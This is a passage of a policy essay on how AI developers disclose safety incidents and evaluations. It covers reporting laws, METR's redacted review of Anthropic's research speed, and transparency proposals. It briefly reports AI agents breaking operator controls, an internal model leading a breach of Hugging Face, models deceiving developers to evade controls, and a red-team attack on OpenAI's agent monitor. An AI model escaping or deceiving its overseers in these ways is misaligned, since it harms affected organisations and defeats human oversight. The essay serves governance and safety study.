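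These results don't show that anyone broke the law, because American securities rules require companies to disclose only what matters to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search company websites, blogs or press releases, where a developer would normally publish a safety report. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents, and the study leaves out private companies such as Anthropic. Still, the study shows that general openness about AI risk can spread widely without prompting companies to report what went wrong.

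### How voluntary practice became law

Legislators have since made some of the open companies' practices mandatory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Anthropic and others were already doing much of this. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete.

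The European Union took a similar approach. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply and draws heavily on existing safety frameworks. Developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as focused on "specific regulatory obligations".

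Voluntary disclosure probably made these laws easier to pass, because it gave legislators a working model to copy and made it harder for other companies to claim that the requirements were impossible to meet. Companies that were already open also had a commercial reason to support rules that would impose the same costs on their rivals. Legislation may be the most effective way for openness to spread, because it doesn't depend on customers noticing when a competitor discloses nothing.

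The rules differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must report:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own procedure | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |
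| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | EU and national authorities |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors in a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides that they matter | Investors |

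### What the laws miss

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the standard. New York and Illinois have shortened the reporting deadline, but that makes no difference if developers don't have to report the incident.

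The European rules are broader but less clear. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, but arguably not the Hugging Face breach. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories, and that reports under the code go to the authorities, not the public.

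No federal law in the United States fills these gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if nobody has lost data, money or anything else that existing laws protect. In October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The guidance also covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company. Google's case might still fall outside the definition, since Irregular had left internet access open by mistake.

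A company can also face consequences for disclosing something it had no duty to disclose. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a breach that state law did not require it to report. GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly.

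Legal protection for developers that disclose and a legal duty that penalizes silence should work better together than separately. Rivals would also learn less about a developer's capabilities if its reports were confidential. But other developers could not learn from those reports, as Anthropic learned from what OpenAI disclosed, unless the authorities passed the lessons on. The European rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely, and GovAI wants reporting laws to ensure that someone does.

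Rules for developers also miss incidents caused by people who run open-weight models on their own computers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore call for reporting that doesn't rely on the developer, which may never learn what others have done with its model.

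The most secretive developers may face no pressure to disclose. California's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which could exempt a small company with a very capable model. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and it excludes military systems. A state project that doesn't sell or release its models has no customers to lose and no regulator to satisfy, so neither unraveling nor these laws give it a reason to publish.

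## Choosing what to disclose and to whom

Reporting laws fix who receives an incident report. A developer that discloses voluntarily can choose its audience, along with how much to tell them and when. Its main options look roughly like this:

| Channel | What a rival learns | What the public can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything in the document | The evidence and the reasoning | It helps careless and malicious readers too, and nobody can take it back |
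| Redacted report | The conclusions, and a hint of what the developer considers valuable | Only what the developer left in | The developer can cut what embarrasses it as well as what is dangerous |
| Outside evaluator with inside access | Whatever the developer lets the evaluator publish | The evaluator's methods, terms and past record | The developer can refuse or select data, and the evaluator can leak or become too friendly |
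| Confidential report to government | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Very little | The developer can decline, and officials may lack the skill or power to act |
| Sharing among developers | Everything, if the rival belongs to the group | Almost nothing | Companies distrust each other and face legal obstacles |

The choice is hardest when the evidence that would let outsiders check a safety claim would also help rivals build better AI. Anthropic and METR faced this problem in autumn 2026, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

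### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see much more than the public can and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. By October, it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

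METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, holding around fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

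METR's access had limits. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. But METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

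Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind that judgement vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
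| Same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It also saw that a single piece of inside information can be very misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. If Anthropic had published only the polls, they would have been alarming and almost useless.

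### What readers have to take on trust

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

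Readers can dispute the benchmark analysis because METR published it, but they have to trust METR about the rest, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters most for predicting whether the research will speed up further. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR overlooked one. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data.

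The redactions protect Anthropic's methods, but competitors still learn that using AI to do AI research has worked, roughly how well, and that experienced outsiders saw nothing to prevent further gains. As with GPT-3, knowing that the approach works may help a capable rival more than the details would. In this case, though, the news was probably not much of a surprise, because OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already presented previously unreported internal data on the subject.

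It is harder to judge whether the redacted details would have sped up a competitor. They may well have, since they included measurements from several stages of training. But Anthropic, which made this claim, also had commercial reasons to keep the details private, whatever their effect on safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR passed on Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, so readers have no independent opinion on whether the redactions were necessary.

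A developer can also hide information through the wording of a summary. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have given competitors hardly any extra information, so the fear of helping them doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't use it.

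METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier speed, it had made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate by then.

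### Better and worse terms for evaluators

Redaction doesn't always damage a report. OpenAI had METR leave some material out of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, who works at METR, said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. The redactions in the November assessment did more damage because they removed most of the argument.

The developer's control over the text also matters. For a September 2026 summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. In November, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. The November arrangement is better because a company that can only delete evidence has a harder time softening the evaluator's conclusions.

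Evaluators with access sometimes disagree with their hosts in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR didn't examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator that has seen the material is well placed to judge that, and asking it to do so would close one of the larger gaps in these arrangements.

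METR reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that it was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator has no such reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a pilot assessment of four companies' internal agents. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could publish. One report on several companies can show problems they share. But if a participant can also leave quietly before publication, the report may cover only companies that are content with its findings. A silent exit would protect the worst performer, because readers can't think badly of a company for leaving if they never knew it took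 part. An evaluator can avoid this by announcing the participants at the start.

A developer that shares its training secrets with an evaluator also gives a secretive rival one more place to look for them, and an evaluator that works for several developers is a tempting target for spies. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March 2026, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

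METR also conceded after an earlier review that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Inside access therefore works best with the developers that least need checking, those that want the evaluator to succeed.

### Telling a government in confidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused a week later. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

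Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that publication could help competitors, a reason that does not obviously apply to a committee that keeps the report to itself. Byrne (2026) made this point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, adding that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI developers put competition before public safety. A legislature can sometimes compel an answer. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena the complete version.

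Voluntary government testing has the same weakness. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. But in a written answer of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister told MPs that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before their release. Both statements may be true, but the public can't tell from them which models AISI has tested.

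Companies have some reason to worry about what happens to their secrets. Another committee's letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), questioned the position of Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research funding agency ARIA and had also taken a lobbying role with Anthropic. The committee asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. It had no evidence that this had happened, but a competitor of Anthropic might hesitate to confide in a government that allows such arrangements.

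A report that stays confidential can protect its sender, and in Ding's model, a private channel to defenders also makes rivals much less likely to react to public warnings.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued for much more openness than Anthropic allowed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about auditors who verify companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. In Cotra's view the field first needs far more concrete evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI, and evaluators should publish as much of it as they can. The argument is that public evidence would do three things:

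- **Let developers learn from each other.** Researchers at AI companies already read competitors' papers and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring, but rarely find enough detail to copy.
- **Bring in outside scientists.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like anybody else, but have much less to gain from faster progress than the companies' own staff.
- **Expose bad evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could hire a friendly one.

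A private exchange among developers might achieve the first of these without informing anyone else. But Cotra says companies have tried this and found it very difficult, because sharing details with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. A private exchange would also leave out developers that don't want to join. If the most secretive companies are the least careful, their safety most needs improving, and a public report is the only channel in the table that reliably reaches them.

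Cotra's argument is most convincing for evidence about how models misbehave and how well safeguards work, which doesn't help a rival much. It is less convincing for the November assessment, which was about the speed of AI research, so the evidence about the risk was largely evidence about how to do that research faster. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around some redactions that protect companies' intellectual property, but if those redactions cover most of the important evidence, outside scientists can't contribute much.

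### How much would leak under AI 2040

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project would publish far more than Cotra asks for. Its AI 2040 plan imagines a deal in which the United States and China limit the pace of AI development and check each other's data centres. The group compared several ways to handle the research inside those centres, and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each:

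| Regime | What leaves the research centres | Guess at the share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results, open to everybody | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports that both governments approve, and researchers who go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Neither reports nor researchers | 14% |

Finished models would still go to separate centres that serve customers. The group also considered banning large-scale research altogether, so that there would be no new algorithms to leak.

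The percentages are very rough, and the group notes that its members are not security experts. If the figures are even approximately right, though, redaction achieves surprisingly little. Moving from total to filtered transparency cuts the leak by less than a third, because researchers can memorise an algorithm and leave with it. Only keeping the researchers inside and cutting off their communications reduces the leak by much. No company does this today, so a real company's secrets probably leak at a rate closer to the middle row than the bottom one.

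Even under total transparency, model weights, some training data and some settings would stay in a database that no human could read directly. To make the weights harder to steal, the centre would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and copy it to a public record. A model the size of DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each, would take about 18 days to smuggle out using the entire connection. The limit would give someone time to notice a theft, but wouldn't make theft impossible.

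The AI Futures Project accepts that openness would help covert projects but recommends it anyway because it worries more about bad regulation. Under secrecy, a few officials would have to decide which capabilities and methods were too dangerous, and the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. If the research were public, outsiders could find mistakes in a company's safety argument, and governments could draw on many independent analyses. The group's main protection against covert projects is to slow the discovery of new algorithms so that there is less to leak.

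The group also expects openness to weaken the motive to race. At present, a company that finds a better algorithm gains an advantage. If its competitors could all see the algorithm immediately, the company would have less reason to look for it, particularly if it made models more dangerous. The group's example is research into models that "think" in a form people can't read. Many researchers would rather avoid this, but each company fears that another will try it first. Under total transparency, each could see that the others were not trying, and none could keep the benefit to itself. Under filtered transparency, a company would still have something to gain, and so a reason to tell the auditors that the work was harmless.

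Bostrom feared nearly the opposite from open science, because it shrinks the leader's head start. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, cutting the lead between bitter rivals from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 95%. Sharing would also have to lower enmity from 1 to 0.25 just to bring the risk back to 80%. Enmity might fall that far under a treaty that limits everyone's pace and lets the loser keep up, but this seems unlikely if companies can still compete by buying more chips.

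The plan has other weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. A company that has to publish every result may avoid tests that could make it look bad. The leading companies would object to giving up their advantage, and much of the US government would object to showing American research to China. A developer that adopted the plan alone would also miss most of the benefits, because it would give away its algorithms while its secretive rivals kept theirs and carried on racing.

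### Letting rivals use internal models

Under a more modest proposal, internal model transparency, developers would share the finished model instead of the research behind it. Once a company let its own staff use a model, it would have to offer it to researchers at competing companies.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for coding and Google DeepMind has the best one for science. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a science model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind's researchers can use Anthropic's coding model too, Anthropic loses that advantage, and DeepMind may even build the better science model because it has better scientific data. Each company would then prefer to let another pay for the AI that automates AI research, so they would all invest less in it. Companies seem to value this kind of advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI's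 staff had been using shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

Competitors could also test each other's unreleased models for dangers. An internal OpenAI model led the breach of Hugging Face, and safety teams elsewhere might have spotted the problem if they could have examined the model. Inspectors' work would be fairly simple, mainly checking that outsiders got the same model as staff.

That check could still be difficult, because a company might offer competitors a weaker version or charge them an absurd price. By its own account, the proposal would probably also speed up AI progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among more companies. Coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would keep building them anyway.

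Distillation is another problem, because a competitor with legitimate access to an internal model could train its own model on that model's answers months earlier than it can now. A rule that covered only American companies would keep Chinese developers out, but every additional user makes it easier for someone to pass the answers on. The proposal therefore suits a group of developers that all have to share, but offers little to a single developer that wants to set an example.

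### A training method, a dangerous ability and an incident

A developer that discovers a better way to use AI agents in its research has good reason to keep the method from competitors, but it can still share the details with an evaluator, who can publish an opinion on the risk, including whether the secrecy is justified. The developer should also decide when to reconsider withholding the method. If half of such methods leak anyway, withholding one that would save a rival six months delays the rival by only three months on average, and the benefit shrinks as others make the same discovery. Redactions in AI reports could expire after a year or so unless an evaluator sees a reason to extend them, much as IBBIS can lift its restrictions on the DNA-screening results.

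The right audience for a dangerous-capability result depends on who can act on it. If a model can break into computer systems, software maintainers and the government should hear first, as they would about a software flaw, and the public report should leave out the testers' techniques.

Software maintainers can't patch the acceleration of AI research. Legislators and voters have to respond to it, so a warning that reaches only specialists achieves little. Anthropic was right to let METR publish its headline estimate, even though rivals would read it too. It could have gone further with little downside by stating its own uncertainty plainly in August and showing the committee the full report in confidence. The timing of disclosure should also depend on when staff start using a model, because a model can affect research, or escape, before the company releases it.

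An incident report can usually be the most open of the three. The developer should tell the affected organisation immediately, then inform the authorities and the public as soon as it understands the cause. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good precedent. METR published an account of its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. This openness was possible because the important facts were what the agents did and which controls failed, and a competitor can do little with those except check its own controls.

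Weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed are the main exception. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer in that position can immediately announce that the weaknesses exist, but withhold the details until it has fixed the weaknesses and warned any other companies that use a similar design.
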